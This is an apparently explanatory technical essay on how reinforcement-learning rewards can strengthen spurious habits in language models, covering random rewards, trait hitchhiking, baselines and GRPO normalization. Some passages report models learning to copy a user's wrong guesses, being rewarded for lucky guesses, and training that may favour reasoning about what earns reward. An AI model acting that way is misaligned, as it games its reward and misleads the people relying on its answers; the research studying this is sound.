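Other training examples can already supply such information. If many sentences mention a yellow hat, the correct translation of that phrase is the same in all of them, while the coincidences vary. The man may wear a red shirt in one scene and a green one in the next. Guu and colleagues point out that the training updates toward spurious programs may then cancel out, while those toward the correct program add up.

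### Testing one program on several images

In *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples*, Goldman, Latcinnik and colleagues (2018) trained a model to read a statement such as "There is a small yellow item not touching any wall" and write a program that decides whether it is true of an image. There are only two possible results, so a random program is right about half the time. But each statement came with four images, and Goldman and colleagues rewarded a program only if it was right on all four, which cuts the chance of a lucky success from 1/2 to 1/16.

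Their best system was right on 85.7% of images, and it was right on all four images for 67.4% of statements. When they rewarded each image separately, these figures fell to 58.2% and 11.2%. Always answering "true" would have been right on 55.3% of images.

The figure of 1/16 applies to programs that are no better than a coin flip. A program that ignores the word "small" will agree with the correct one on most images. If the two agree 90% of the time, the spurious program has a 66% chance of passing on all four images, and it takes about 20 images to reduce this to 12%. The number of candidates also matters. If 1,600 spurious programs pass on one image, and each has an even chance on any other, about 200 would remain after three more images. It would take 11 images after the first to bring the expected number below one.

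More images help only if they differ in the right way, for instance by showing the man in the yellow hat in a different shirt.

### What the stricter test costs

A stricter test makes rewards rarer, so an untrained model may have nothing to learn from. Goldman and colleagues ran into this problem when they applied the method of Guu and colleagues to their task. The method had to pass all four images to earn a reward, yet it was right on only 53.2% of images, slightly worse than always answering "true". To get training started, they wrote programs by hand for 106 sentence patterns and generated thousands of examples from them. They also stored patterns that had earned rewards and used them to guide later searches.

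The test can also work badly when success depends partly on luck. Strategies A and B from earlier succeed 50% and 60% of the time. If a reward requires four successes in a row, A earns it 6% of the time and B 13%. The ratio between them has improved, but 87% of B's attempts now earn nothing. Averaging the four results would keep more of the information, so it is better for measuring a strategy whose results vary by chance. The strict test is best for exposing a program that always works in one scene and fails in others.

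Later researchers compared programs without four images for every sentence. In *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing*, Gupta, Singh and Gardner (2021) gave a bonus to programs that translated a phrase the same way in two different sentences. They also redesigned the programming language so that a phrase would have the same translation wherever it appeared. Together, the changes raised the share of test statements judged correctly for all four images from 64.3% to 74.0%. On the development data, most of the gain came from the new language.

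Lee, Kim and Jung (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering*, ran the successful programs for each sentence on 80 other images. They had no correct results for these images, so they compared the programs with one another and removed those that disagreed too often with the majority. This added about one percentage point to the share of sentences judged correctly on all four of their images. The method also required a wider search for programs, because a vote among a few candidates is unreliable. If most of the candidates share one mistake, the vote will remove the correct program.

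All of these checks require rerunning the same program in a new setting, which takes a fraction of a second. A language model's written solution to a maths problem can't be run on a different problem. A developer can change the numbers in the problem and let the model try again, but the model may use a different method. Success on the new version is evidence about the policy as a whole but doesn't show whether the original solution was sound.

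## Habits strengthened by rewards that carry no information

A grader with a Youden's index of zero rewards right and wrong answers at the same rate, so training with it should leave accuracy unchanged on average. Yet some models improve a great deal with such a grader. Training can also make habits more common even when they have no effect on the reward.

### Training on coin flips

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in maths, with GRPO and several different rewards. The model began by solving 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 maths problems. These are the gains after 300 updates:

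| Reward | Which answers earned it | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct key | Right answers | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Answers that matched the original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect key | Answers that matched a common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | Half of all answers, by coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin flip produced almost three-quarters of the gain from rewarding them with a correct answer key. Rewarding 70%, 30% or even 0.1% of answers at random eventually worked about as well as the coin flip, though at different speeds.

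GRPO subtracts the group average from each reward, so when rewards are random and most of the rewarded answers are right, most of the penalized ones are right too. Random rewards must therefore have helped for some reason other than that most of the rewarded answers were right.

The most visible change was in the model's style. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28% of the rest. Random rewards gradually raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. Shao and colleagues also got part of the accuracy gain without any training, by making each answer begin "Let's solve this using Python", which raised accuracy to 64.4%.

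When the model was trained with a correct answer key, its use of code also rose at first, but it fell again as the model got better at reasoning in words. Random rewards provided no training signal for that later decline.

Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight more models. The general-purpose Qwen models improved with most of the rewards, but the Llama and OLMo models usually gained little from the uninformative rewards, and some got worse. One OLMo model already wrote code in 98% of its answers. It was right only 21% of the time with code and 40% without, so strengthening this habit would not help. The Python opening cut the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 36.8% to 15.2%.

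### Why noise might push in one direction

In the revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the trend to clipping. GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of rollouts, and clipping limits how much those updates can change a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token that starts at a probability of 2% gets no further push once it reaches 2.4%, while one that starts at 80% can rise to 96%. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but the limit stops rare tokens after a smaller rise, which favors whatever the model already does.

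The researchers removed clipping in three ways, two of which made only one update per batch. None of these runs reproduced the steady rise in code use and accuracy over 650 updates. Accuracy rose with some random seeds and fell with others. So in this model, clipping seems to have made the random rewards push the model in a consistent direction.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They derive a bound on the clipping effect and argue that clipping doesn't provide a useful learning signal. In their account, it makes the model's outputs less varied, but that alone doesn't improve accuracy. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. Some of these models were distilled, meaning they had learned from a stronger model's outputs, which may be why the Llama results differ from those of Shao and colleagues.

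Another explanation is contamination, in which a model has already seen the test problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that random rewards switch Qwen from reasoning to recalling memorized answers. However, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of the conclusion. Newer problems provide a cleaner test. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a maths competition, random rewards raised the Qwen model's score by 10.2 points. On the 2025 edition, written after the models' training data ended, rewards not based on the correct answers changed its score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Contamination could explain much of that difference.

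Some of the gain may also come from a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized results for the same models, and looked for evaluation mistakes. Shao and colleagues themselves found that the Qwen model was so sensitive to its prompt that even meaningless placeholder text could raise its initial score significantly. If a model starts with an unsuitable prompt, training may improve its score just by making it answer in a more suitable way.

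Chen and colleagues instead emphasize the model's strength. A more accurate model gives fewer wrong answers, so random rewards reinforce fewer of them and training does less damage.

### The same lottery for two models

*Probe with Participation Trophies* tested whether the quality of the rollouts is enough to explain the gains. It compared two versions of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. The earlier one came from the end of general pre-training, and the later one had then trained on another 5 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text. Each version wrote a set of rollouts, and both versions trained on both sets. Within each set, they received exactly the same random rewards. There were 16 runs of 500 updates for each combination, with synthetic arithmetic problems as the test:

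| Rollouts from | Model trained | Initial accuracy | Best final accuracy | Mean gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 |

The later version gained more from identical data, so the rollouts can't be the whole explanation, but the evidence is uneven. On the earlier version's rollouts, the mean gain over 16 runs was 4.5 points, but the best run gained 66.5 and the other 15 averaged only about 0.4. On the later version's rollouts, the advantage is spread across many more runs. Without the best run in each group, the later version still gained about 11.7 points on average, compared with 2.3 for the earlier one.

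Both versions also gained more from the later version's rollouts, as expected from Chen and colleagues' explanation. But a model's current accuracy is a poor guide to the accuracy it can reach with training. Two other OLMo checkpoints both started at 3.5%, but their best runs reached 8.5% and 55% when training rewarded correct answers.

A second experiment replaced each maths question in training with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. Accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Memorized test answers are unlikely to explain this gain, because the test problems were synthetic. More likely, the instruction prompted the model to use its existing habits for solving maths problems, and in some runs the random updates strengthened a useful one.

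The best of the 32 runs also overstates how well training on these rewards works. Picking that run requires knowing the right answers, so the choice adds information that the rewards didn't contain. A developer who does a single run gets whichever habit was strengthened by chance.

### How training moves a trait that it doesn't reward

The biologist George Price wrote an equation in 1970 for how a trait's average changes from one generation to the next. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the same equation describes an update to a language model. Let $s$ measure how much of a trait an output has, for example 1 if the answer contains a table and 0 if it doesn't. Let $\omega$ be the output's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The average level of the trait, $T$, then changes by:

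$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

The second term covers traits whose score can change while the output stays the same, such as activity inside the model. It is zero for a trait like whether an answer contains a table, because the text alone determines the score.

The new average is $\mathbb{E}[\omega s]$, the old average with each output reweighted by $\omega$. Since $\omega$ averages 1, subtracting the old average $\mathbb{E}[s]$ leaves exactly the covariance. Suppose 25% of answers contain a table and an update makes each of them 1.2 times as likely. The covariance is 0.25 × 1.2 − 0.25 = 0.05, so the share of answers with a table rises to 30%.

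The reward enters the equation only through its effect on $\omega$, so a trait can spread because it leads to success or merely because it accompanies success. Soubki and colleagues call the second case hitchhiking. They compare it to the work of the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev, who bred foxes only for tameness and also got floppy ears and spotted coats.

Calculating $\omega$ requires the updated model, so the equation can account for a change after it happens but can't forecast where training will end up.

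### Learning to copy a hint

To test the equation, Soubki and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on four-choice arithmetic questions. In five conditions, each prompt included a user's guess, which was correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. A control condition had no guesses. Only correct answers earned a reward, whether or not they matched the guess. Each condition had three runs of 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight responses to each question.

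The test used 512 questions, each with two different wrong guesses from the user. The score was how much more often the model chose a wrong option when the user suggested it than when the user suggested another wrong option. A model that ignores the guess scores 0, and one that always copies it scores 1.

When the training guesses were right at least half the time, the models ended up copying almost every wrong guess in the test. The effect was close to zero when the guesses were right 10% or 25% of the time, or when there were no guesses in training. The Price equation's total change was within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

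The models copied only when copying earned more reward than guessing at random. A random choice among four options is right 25% of the time, and copying a guess that is right half the time doubles that rate. Calculating the answer would be better still, but the models were small and were told to reply with just one letter.

The copying could also perpetuate itself. If all eight responses to a question copy the same guess, they all earn the same reward, so training on that question doesn't push the model toward doing the arithmetic.

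### What a chance covariance can do

Copying a guess did earn more reward in some of those runs. Training can also make a trait more or less common when it has no effect on reward, because in a small group of samples the trait will often correlate with reward by chance.

Take eight rollouts, four of which contain a table, and let a coin flip decide each reward. Suppose three of the four with tables earn a reward, and only one of the other four does. The group average is 0.5, so the advantages of the rollouts with tables add up to 3(0.5) − 0.5 = 1. If a single parameter, the log-odds of using a table, controls the trait, the update is:

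$$\Delta\,\text{log-odds} = \frac{\eta}{G}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{tables}} A_i = \frac{1}{8} \times 1 = 0.125$$

With a learning rate $\eta$ of 1, the share of answers with tables rises from 50% to 53.1%, and the covariance in the Price equation is 0.031. A result at least this lopsided, in either direction, happens in 29% of such groups.

The next group is as likely to reverse the change as to extend it, but the changes still accumulate as a random walk. If each update uses one group of eight, after 100 updates about three runs in ten will use tables in less than 30% or more than 70% of answers. Because updates have little effect on rare strategies, a habit that has drifted down to 1% of answers will probably stay rare for a long time, even though nothing was wrong with it.

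Larger batches make this drift much slower. If an update averages over 64 prompts and the trait is common to all of them, the standard deviation of each step is an eighth as large, and drifting as far takes 64 times as many updates. Soubki and colleagues also followed 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model during maths training. The five that had almost no correlation with the reward at the start stayed close to their original levels overall, though some moved temporarily. Each update averaged over 32 questions, and training lasted only 20 updates, so there was little time for drift.

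Drift should produce different habits in different runs, as with the pigeons that developed different rituals. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes something similar. A 2-billion-parameter Qwen model answered questions, mostly about itself, and scored each answer from 0 to 9, with the score used as its reward. Zhong ran 60 copies, 30 with each of two ways of asking for the score. Each run started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, with only four groups per update. All 60 ended up somewhat different. Some claimed human-like feelings, one type sounded like a party loyalist, and another produced hyphenated nonsense. Chance probably determined the direction of each run, but the rewards weren't random. Because the model judged its own answers, training changed its scoring along with its persona, and the changed scoring could then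 favor the new persona.

By contrast, training with random rewards and clipping moved the Qwen maths model toward code each time, which suggests a bias in the algorithm or the model.

### More varied training

Training on many kinds of task should make accidental habits less likely to spread. If tables happen to accompany success in a batch of algebra problems and failure in a batch of coding tasks, the two effects tend to cancel.

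A trait that helps a little in every environment becomes more common, because its effects add up. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework called trait selection decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is to reason about what will earn reward and then do it.

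*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler mathematical model. Enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very unlikely at the start, though the less likely it is, the more variety is needed. So variety is a good defense against habits that spread by luck, but it may encourage reward-seeking, which is a worse habit than adding unnecessary tables.

### When the model's own vote is the reward

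A majority vote is usually more informative than a coin flip. *Spurious Rewards* had the original model answer each training question 64 times and used its most common answer as the answer key. Training with this key produced nearly the same gain as training with the correct one.

The vote fails when the model's most common answer is wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and spreads the rest across many other answers. A vote of 64 samples will pick that wrong answer more than 80% of the time. A vote of 640 will pick it almost every time, because taking more samples only makes the vote more likely to match the model's most common answer. Training then rewards the wrong answer whenever the model gives it, as it would if the answer key were wrong.

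In the experiment with incorrect keys, Shao and colleagues used only questions on which the vote was wrong, yet accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 24.1 points. They suggest that many wrong answers come from mostly sound reasoning, and that the reward also taught the model to present an answer clearly. Some of the supposedly wrong answers may also have been right, as Zhu and Kang found in similar data. But a higher average score on new problems doesn't show that the model corrected its mistakes on the training questions.

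Because that key stayed fixed, training couldn't change the vote. TTRL, another method that Shao and colleagues tested, takes new votes as the model changes. If training makes a wrong answer more common, that answer wins the next vote by a larger margin and earns more reward. TTRL produced large gains in the Qwen models but often none in the others. This feedback can help a strong model whose errors are scattered, but a model that keeps making the same error will tend to make it even more often.

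### A faster program beats a better one

Lock-in can also happen when the rewards are accurate. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write programs that solve data problems. On one text-classification task, the model settled on logistic regression, a simple method that scored 0.64 and ran in under a second. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.65 but took longer.

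The cause was the way the system collected rollouts. Many copies of the agent worked at the same time, and each sent in its result when its program finished. In a training period of length $T$, the number of results from program type $x$ is roughly:

$$n_x \approx \frac{\pi(x)\,T}{\Delta t_x}$$

Here $\pi(x)$ is the probability that the agent writes a program of type $x$, and $\Delta t_x$ is how long that program takes to run. Suppose the agent is equally likely to write a random forest or a logistic regression, but the random forest takes 30 times as long to run, and the baseline is 0.50. Each random forest result gets a slightly larger advantage, 0.15 instead of 0.14. But logistic regression returns 30 results for every one from the random forest, so its advantages add up to 4.2, compared with 0.15. Very slow programs may also time out and earn nothing.

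A gap of 0.01 could be noise on this task, because average scores over three runs had a standard error of about that size. But the bias toward fast programs doesn't depend on noise. Running more trials the same way would repeat it, because the faster program would again supply most of the updates.

To correct this, the researchers multiplied each update by the program's running time, which cancels the $\Delta t_x$ in the formula. With this change, the agent in one comparison found gradient boosting, a slower method that scored 0.67, while ordinary training stopped at 0.62. Across tasks, the best solutions improved by an average of 3.85%. Running times still fell during training because the programs that scored well were usually fast.

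## Baselines

A baseline such as the average reward gives failures a negative advantage, so a strategy that succeeded by chance becomes less likely when it later fails. The usual argument for baselines, however, is that they reduce the variance of the gradient estimate.

### The same average update

The probabilities of all possible rollouts sum to 1, so raising one must lower others. When the policy samples its own rollouts, the direction that makes a sampled rollout more likely therefore averages to zero:

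$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\right] = \sum_\tau \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(\tau) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Subtracting the same number from every reward leaves the average update unchanged, because it only adds a multiple of this zero. The number, called a baseline, can depend on the prompt but not on the rollout it applies to, and it can greatly reduce the variance of the updates. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the raw reward as a measure of how good an outcome was, and the adjusted reward as a measure of how good it was compared with what the learner expected.

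Suppose again that A always pays 0.5 and B always pays 0.6, and the learner draws each half the time. The table gives the change in the log-odds of B after one draw under ordinary policy gradient, in multiples of the learning rate:

| Baseline | Learner draws A | Learner draws B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.5 | +1.6 | +0.05 |
| 0 | −0.5 | +0.6 | +0.05 |
| 0.55 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
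| 2.1 | +1.6 | −1.5 | +0.05 |

A baseline of 0.55 removes the noise entirely, and every draw favours B. Baselines of −1 and 2.1 produce updates with the same average and variance, but −1 makes the learner more likely to repeat whatever it just did, while 2.1 makes it less likely to. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) calls these behaviours committal and non-committal, and shows that the difference can determine whether the learner ever settles on the best option.

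### A low baseline commits too early

Most of Chung and colleagues' results concern natural policy gradient, which divides each reward by the probability of the option drawn. In their simplest experiment, the better option gives a reward of 1, the worse one gives 0 and the baseline is −1. The worse option then has an advantage of +1, so drawing it makes it more likely to be drawn again despite its reward of 0. They ran the experiment 100 times at each of three step sizes, for 200 steps each time. 5% of runs ended on the worse option at the smallest step size, and 14% and 22% did at the larger two.

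They also derived a lower bound on the chance that the learner draws the worse option forever. If $\theta_0$ is the starting log-odds of the better option (zero or less), $\alpha$ is the step size and $b$ is a negative baseline, then:

$$P(\text{worse option forever}) \ \ge\ (1-e^{\theta_0})\,(1-e^{\theta_0+\alpha b})^{-1/(\alpha b)}$$

Take $\theta_0 = -1$, which gives the better option a 27% chance at the start, and $b=-1$. For step sizes of 0.1 and 1, the bound is:

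$$0.632 \times 0.667^{10} \approx 0.011, \qquad 0.632 \times 0.865 \approx 0.547$$

So the learner gets stuck at least 1% of the time with the small step and at least 55% with the large one. Multiplying out the probabilities gives about 5% and 64%. With the large step, two draws of the worse option in a row cut the better option's probability from 27% to 3%. With the small step, they cut it only to 22%, which leaves the learner many more chances to draw the better option.

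In this problem, any baseline between 0 and 1 would prevent the failure, because the better option's reward would always be above the baseline and the worse option's always below it. Ordinary policy gradient also depends less on the choice of baseline. Chung and colleagues prove that it reaches the better of two options with any bounded baseline if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, though in their experiments a low baseline could still leave it near a worse option for a long time. A good baseline doesn't make large steps safe. In *Zero Collapse* (2026), a baseline steadied training at one learning rate but did not prevent failed runs at a rate ten times higher.

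A high baseline can keep an agent's behavior too random. Chung and colleagues tested an agent in a grid of four rooms, where nearby goals gave rewards of 0.6 and 0.3 and the farthest gave 1. With the lowest baseline, the agent got stuck on a policy that reached no goal. With higher baselines, it collected more reward but never settled fully on the best route.

### When the lowest variance is the wrong target

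Chung and colleagues constructed a case where the minimum-variance baseline can fail. Three options give rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the learner starts with equal probabilities of choosing each. The baseline is a weighted average of the three rewards, and it starts at about 0.57. The middle option's reward is higher than this, so drawing that option makes the learner more likely to draw it again.

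The weights depend on each option's probability and the size of its gradient. A dominant option has a small gradient, so it gets little weight. As the middle option comes to dominate, the baseline therefore falls toward 0.5, the midpoint of the other two rewards, and the middle option's advantage grows from 0.13 toward 0.2. Under natural policy gradient, this gives the learner some chance of drawing the middle option forever.

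A baseline between 0.7 and 1 has higher variance but avoids the problem. Only the best option then has a positive advantage, so drawing any option makes the best one more likely. Chung and colleagues prove that the learner reaches the best option with probability 1.

This solution requires knowing roughly how much reward the best options give, and it works only if each option's reward is fixed. If A and B each give a reward of 1 or 0, and succeed 50% and 60% of the time, respectively, no baseline can separate them. With any baseline between 0 and 1, a success from A has a positive advantage and a failure from B has a negative one.

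### Trying every option often enough

Chung and colleagues have another remedy that does work with noisy rewards. It changes how the learner samples. A separate rule picks the options instead of the policy, and the update divides each advantage by the probability that this rule gave the option. If $\epsilon_t$ is the lowest probability of any option at step $t$, natural policy gradient converges to the best option whenever:

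$$t\,\epsilon_t^2 \to \infty$$

The result holds for any bounded baseline, provided the rewards are bounded and one option has the highest average reward. The minimum probability can fall over time, but only more slowly than $1/\sqrt{t}$. With two options, a minimum of $0.5/t^{1/4}$ is enough. After 10,000 steps, the learner would still try each option with at least 5% probability.

This keeps the third premise of the lock-in argument, that the learner tries better alternatives less often, from holding. However, the learner also keeps trying poor options, and its updates can be noisier than usual while the options are still about equally likely.

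A language model has too many possible responses for each to get a useful minimum probability. A developer could instead set a minimum for each strategy, but would need to know the strategies and have a way to make the model use them. Hints can make the model use a given strategy, but they carry the risk of bias described earlier.

### A baseline that follows the policy

A more common choice is the value baseline, which is the policy's current average reward. In the three-option problem it also starts at 0.57, but it moves the other way. If the probability of the middle option reaches 90% and the other two remain equally likely, the average is 0.68 and the middle option's advantage is only 0.02. At 99%, the advantage is 0.002. If the best option becomes more than about 2.3 times as likely as the worst, the average exceeds the middle option's reward of 0.7, and drawing the middle option then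 makes that option less likely.

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that the baseline's damping lowers the committal rate of natural policy gradient from infinity to 1, which is slow enough that the learner can't draw one bad option forever. The updates have unbounded variance with or without the baseline, so lower variance can't explain the improvement.

The committal-rate analysis assumes rewards without noise. A separate theorem in the same paper allows noise and guarantees that the expected shortfall shrinks like $1/t$. But the update requires the policy's true average reward, and its step size depends on the true average reward of the sampled option. The step size is also proportional to that option's probability, which cancels the division by that probability that made natural policy gradient so aggressive.

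Recovery can also be extremely slow. In one simulation with 20 options, the learner started with an 88% probability of choosing an option with an average reward of 0.95, while the best option averaged 0.97. The rewards were very noisy, with the best option giving either −2.03 or 3.97. The learner took about 8 million updates to leave the slightly worse option.

Ordinary policy gradient reaches the best option even without a baseline, as the proof described earlier shows. Mei and colleagues found that a baseline improves the constants in that proof by reducing the effective range of the rewards.

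### Noise in a group average

Developers training a language model don't know the policy's true average reward, so GRPO estimates it from a group of rollouts. Each rollout's reward is part of that average, even though a baseline isn't supposed to depend on the rollout it applies to. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, explain why this is harmless in the simple case. For a group of $G$ rollouts, subtracting the whole group's average gives $(G-1)/G$ times the result of subtracting the average of the other rollouts. A lone success among eight has an advantage of 7/8 instead of 1, and a slightly larger learning rate makes up the difference. The argument is no longer exact if the algorithm clips its corrections for differences between the policy that generated the rollouts and the one it is updating. A constant shift in the rewards can then change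 the average update.

The group average is also a noisy estimate, and an error in it can reverse the sign of an advantage. *MC-GRPO* (Kim, 2026) compared the signs from small groups with those from 128 rollouts and found the most disagreement in groups of two and four. Deliberately reversing 5% of the signs during training lowered accuracy by about 4%. With groups of two, replacing the average with the median raised a small model's score on school maths problems from 78.90% to 83.54%, but required one extra rollout. Ordinary training with groups of eight reached 84.53%.

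Complete reversals of this kind require intermediate scores, such as 0.5 for a partly correct answer. If the only scores are 1 and 0, a success can't fall below the group average and a failure can't rise above it.

Noise in a rollout's own reward is harder to remove. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, studied language models that grade travel plans for several people. Rewording a plan without changing its content could change its score. They model each score as the plan's true quality plus a random error. For a plan whose true quality is one standard deviation from the group average, the chance that its advantage has the right sign is:

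$$P(\text{correct sign}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{S}}{\sqrt{1-1/G}}\right)$$

$S$ is the variance of true quality within the group divided by the variance of the errors, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two variances are equal, the chance is 86% with a group of eight and 84% with a very large group. If the standard deviation of the errors is twice that of true quality, the chance drops to 70% with a group of eight. Larger groups improve the estimate of the average but don't correct the error in the individual score.

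Success or failure on a single attempt can be a much noisier measure. In a group with four rollouts from A and four from B, an ideal update would discourage every A and encourage every B. But half of A's rollouts succeed and 40% of B's fail, so about 45% of the advantages have the wrong sign. Replacing the group average with the true average of 0.55 would hardly change this. The update still favours B on average, but only because slightly more than half of the signs are right.

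### Groups that mix easy and hard conditions

A group average is also a poor baseline if some rollouts faced an easier task. *Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) tests GRPO on classical control problems, such as balancing a pole or making a simulated cheetah run. These problems have no prompts, so the paper groups episodes from parallel copies of the environment, which start in different random states.

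Groups of eight generally did better than larger ones, and most of the gap remained when the researchers compared runs after the same number of updates. They suspect that grouping unrelated episodes made the advantages depend on the states each episode happened to visit, and that larger groups made this worse. They did not test this by grouping similar episodes together.

The experiments also compared GRPO with PPO, which uses a critic, a network that learns to predict future reward from the current state. PPO with a critic did best on every task except pole balancing. The methods without a critic performed about equally well, including one that subtracted a random number instead of an average. PPO also gave less weight to distant rewards and updated after shorter stretches of experience, so the critic may not explain all of PPO's advantage.

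Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, isolate the problem with a small example. Three options pay 1, 0.9 and 0.8 in an easy environment, and 0.4, 0.2 and 0 in a hard one. If the options and environments are equally likely, the overall average is 0.55:

| Draw | Advantage with the shared average | Advantage with the environment's own average |
|---|---|---|
| Worst option, easy environment | +0.25 | −0.10 |
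| Best option, hard environment | −0.15 | +0.20 |

With the shared average as its baseline, the learner reinforces a bad choice because conditions were good, and discourages the best choice because conditions were bad. Liu and colleagues prove that the learner still reaches the best option eventually, but with recurring setbacks. On 16 video games with randomly generated levels, they gave the critic, but not the policy, the identity of each episode's environment. This raised the combined score on new levels by 40.8%.

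Rollouts from the same prompt share a task, but they can still face different random conditions. If an outage affects half the rollouts in a group, the group average plays the same role as the shared average in the table.

### Telling a lucky rollout from a good one

Subtracting one number from every reward in a group doesn't change the differences between them. Two rollouts that both earn 1 get the same advantage, even if one solved the problem and the other guessed. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this matters most on multiple-choice questions. The paper also classifies 56% of the problems in a standard maths training set as having answers from a limited range, but a random guess would be right less than 5% of the time on nearly all of those.

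Suppose a model works out the answer to a four-choice question 10% of the time and guesses otherwise. It succeeds on 32.5% of attempts, and 69% of those successes are guesses. With a baseline of 0.325, every success has an advantage of +0.675, whether the model reasoned or guessed.

The difference appears only over many attempts. Guessing fails three times in four, and each failure has an advantage of −0.325, so the average advantage of a guess is:

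$$0.25(0.675) + 0.75(-0.325) = -0.075$$

With a baseline, training discourages guessing overall, even though it reinforces every lucky guess. But a shortcut that always reaches the right answer by coincidence never fails, so a baseline does not make training favor the sound method over it.

For the baseline to discourage guessing, the model must also still reason some of the time. If it only guesses, the average reward and the baseline both fall to 0.25, so the average advantage of a guess is zero.

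## Reward normalization and shared randomness when outcomes are uncertain

Even the best answer often fails when the task is to forecast an event, predict an experiment's result or work with unreliable tools. A forecaster who correctly puts the chance of rain at 70% will still see a dry day three times in ten. On such tasks it matters whether GRPO divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, and whether all the rollouts in a group face the same random events.

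### Rewarding a probability

Developers can reward a forecast with a proper scoring rule, which gives the best average score to a forecaster who reports the true probability. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) names the Brier score and the log score as the usual choices for events. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower Brier score is better, so training uses its negative as the reward. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened.

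Both rules discourage overconfidence through rare, large losses. Under the log score, a forecast of 99% earns 0.35 more than a forecast of 70% if the event happens, but 3.4 less if it doesn't.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, showed that GRPO can remove this protection. In their setup, the model makes several predictions for one question, and the same observed answer determines the reward for all of them. Suppose the true probability is 70%, and half the group reports 70% while the other half reports 80%. These are the advantages of the 80% reports:

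| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without division | +0.067 | −0.203 | −0.014 |
| With division | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

Without the division, the 80% reports gain a little when the event happens and lose three times as much when it doesn't, so training correctly favors 70%. The division makes the gain and the loss the same size, and because the gain comes more often, training favors 80%.

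### A target that keeps moving

The general formula shows why the error grows. Let $r(\hat p, 1)$ be the reward for reporting $\hat p$ if the event happens and $r(\hat p, 0)$ the reward if it doesn't. The group's rewards have mean $\mu_1$ and standard deviation $\sigma_1$ in the first case, and $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ in the second. If $p$ is the true probability and the group is large, the average advantage under GRPO is approximately:

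$$A(\hat p) \approx p\,\frac{r(\hat p,1)-\mu_1}{\sigma_1} + (1-p)\,\frac{r(\hat p,0)-\mu_0}{\sigma_0}$$

Without the two standard deviations, this is the true advantage, which is highest at $\hat p = p$. With them, the result depends on how much the model's current predictions vary. If they cluster tightly around a value $m$ above 50%, the log score varies more when the event doesn't happen, so $\sigma_0$ is larger than $\sigma_1$ and the penalty for overconfidence shrinks. The ratio $\sigma_0/\sigma_1$ is then about $m/(1-m)$, and the update favors a report with these odds:

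$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{m}{1-m}$$

With a true probability of 70% and predictions near 50%, the favored report is the correct 70%. But once the predictions reach 70%, the favored report rises to about 84%, and once they reach 84%, it rises to about 93%. For any event that is more likely than not, the favored report is higher than the current predictions. The Brier score gives the same ratio, and Bereket and Leskovec found a similar bias with it.

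### Simulated questions and gene experiments

To test the theory, Bereket and Leskovec simulated 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with a random rate of "yes" answers. They trained a minimal model to report a probability between 1% and 99% for each category. After training with GRPO, it reported 99% for every category with a rate above one half and 1% for every category with a rate below.

They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on real biological data from an experiment that turned down individual genes with CRISPR, a gene-editing technology, and measured how cells responded. The model had to predict the chance that turning down a given gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity. It was tested on genes that were not in the training data.

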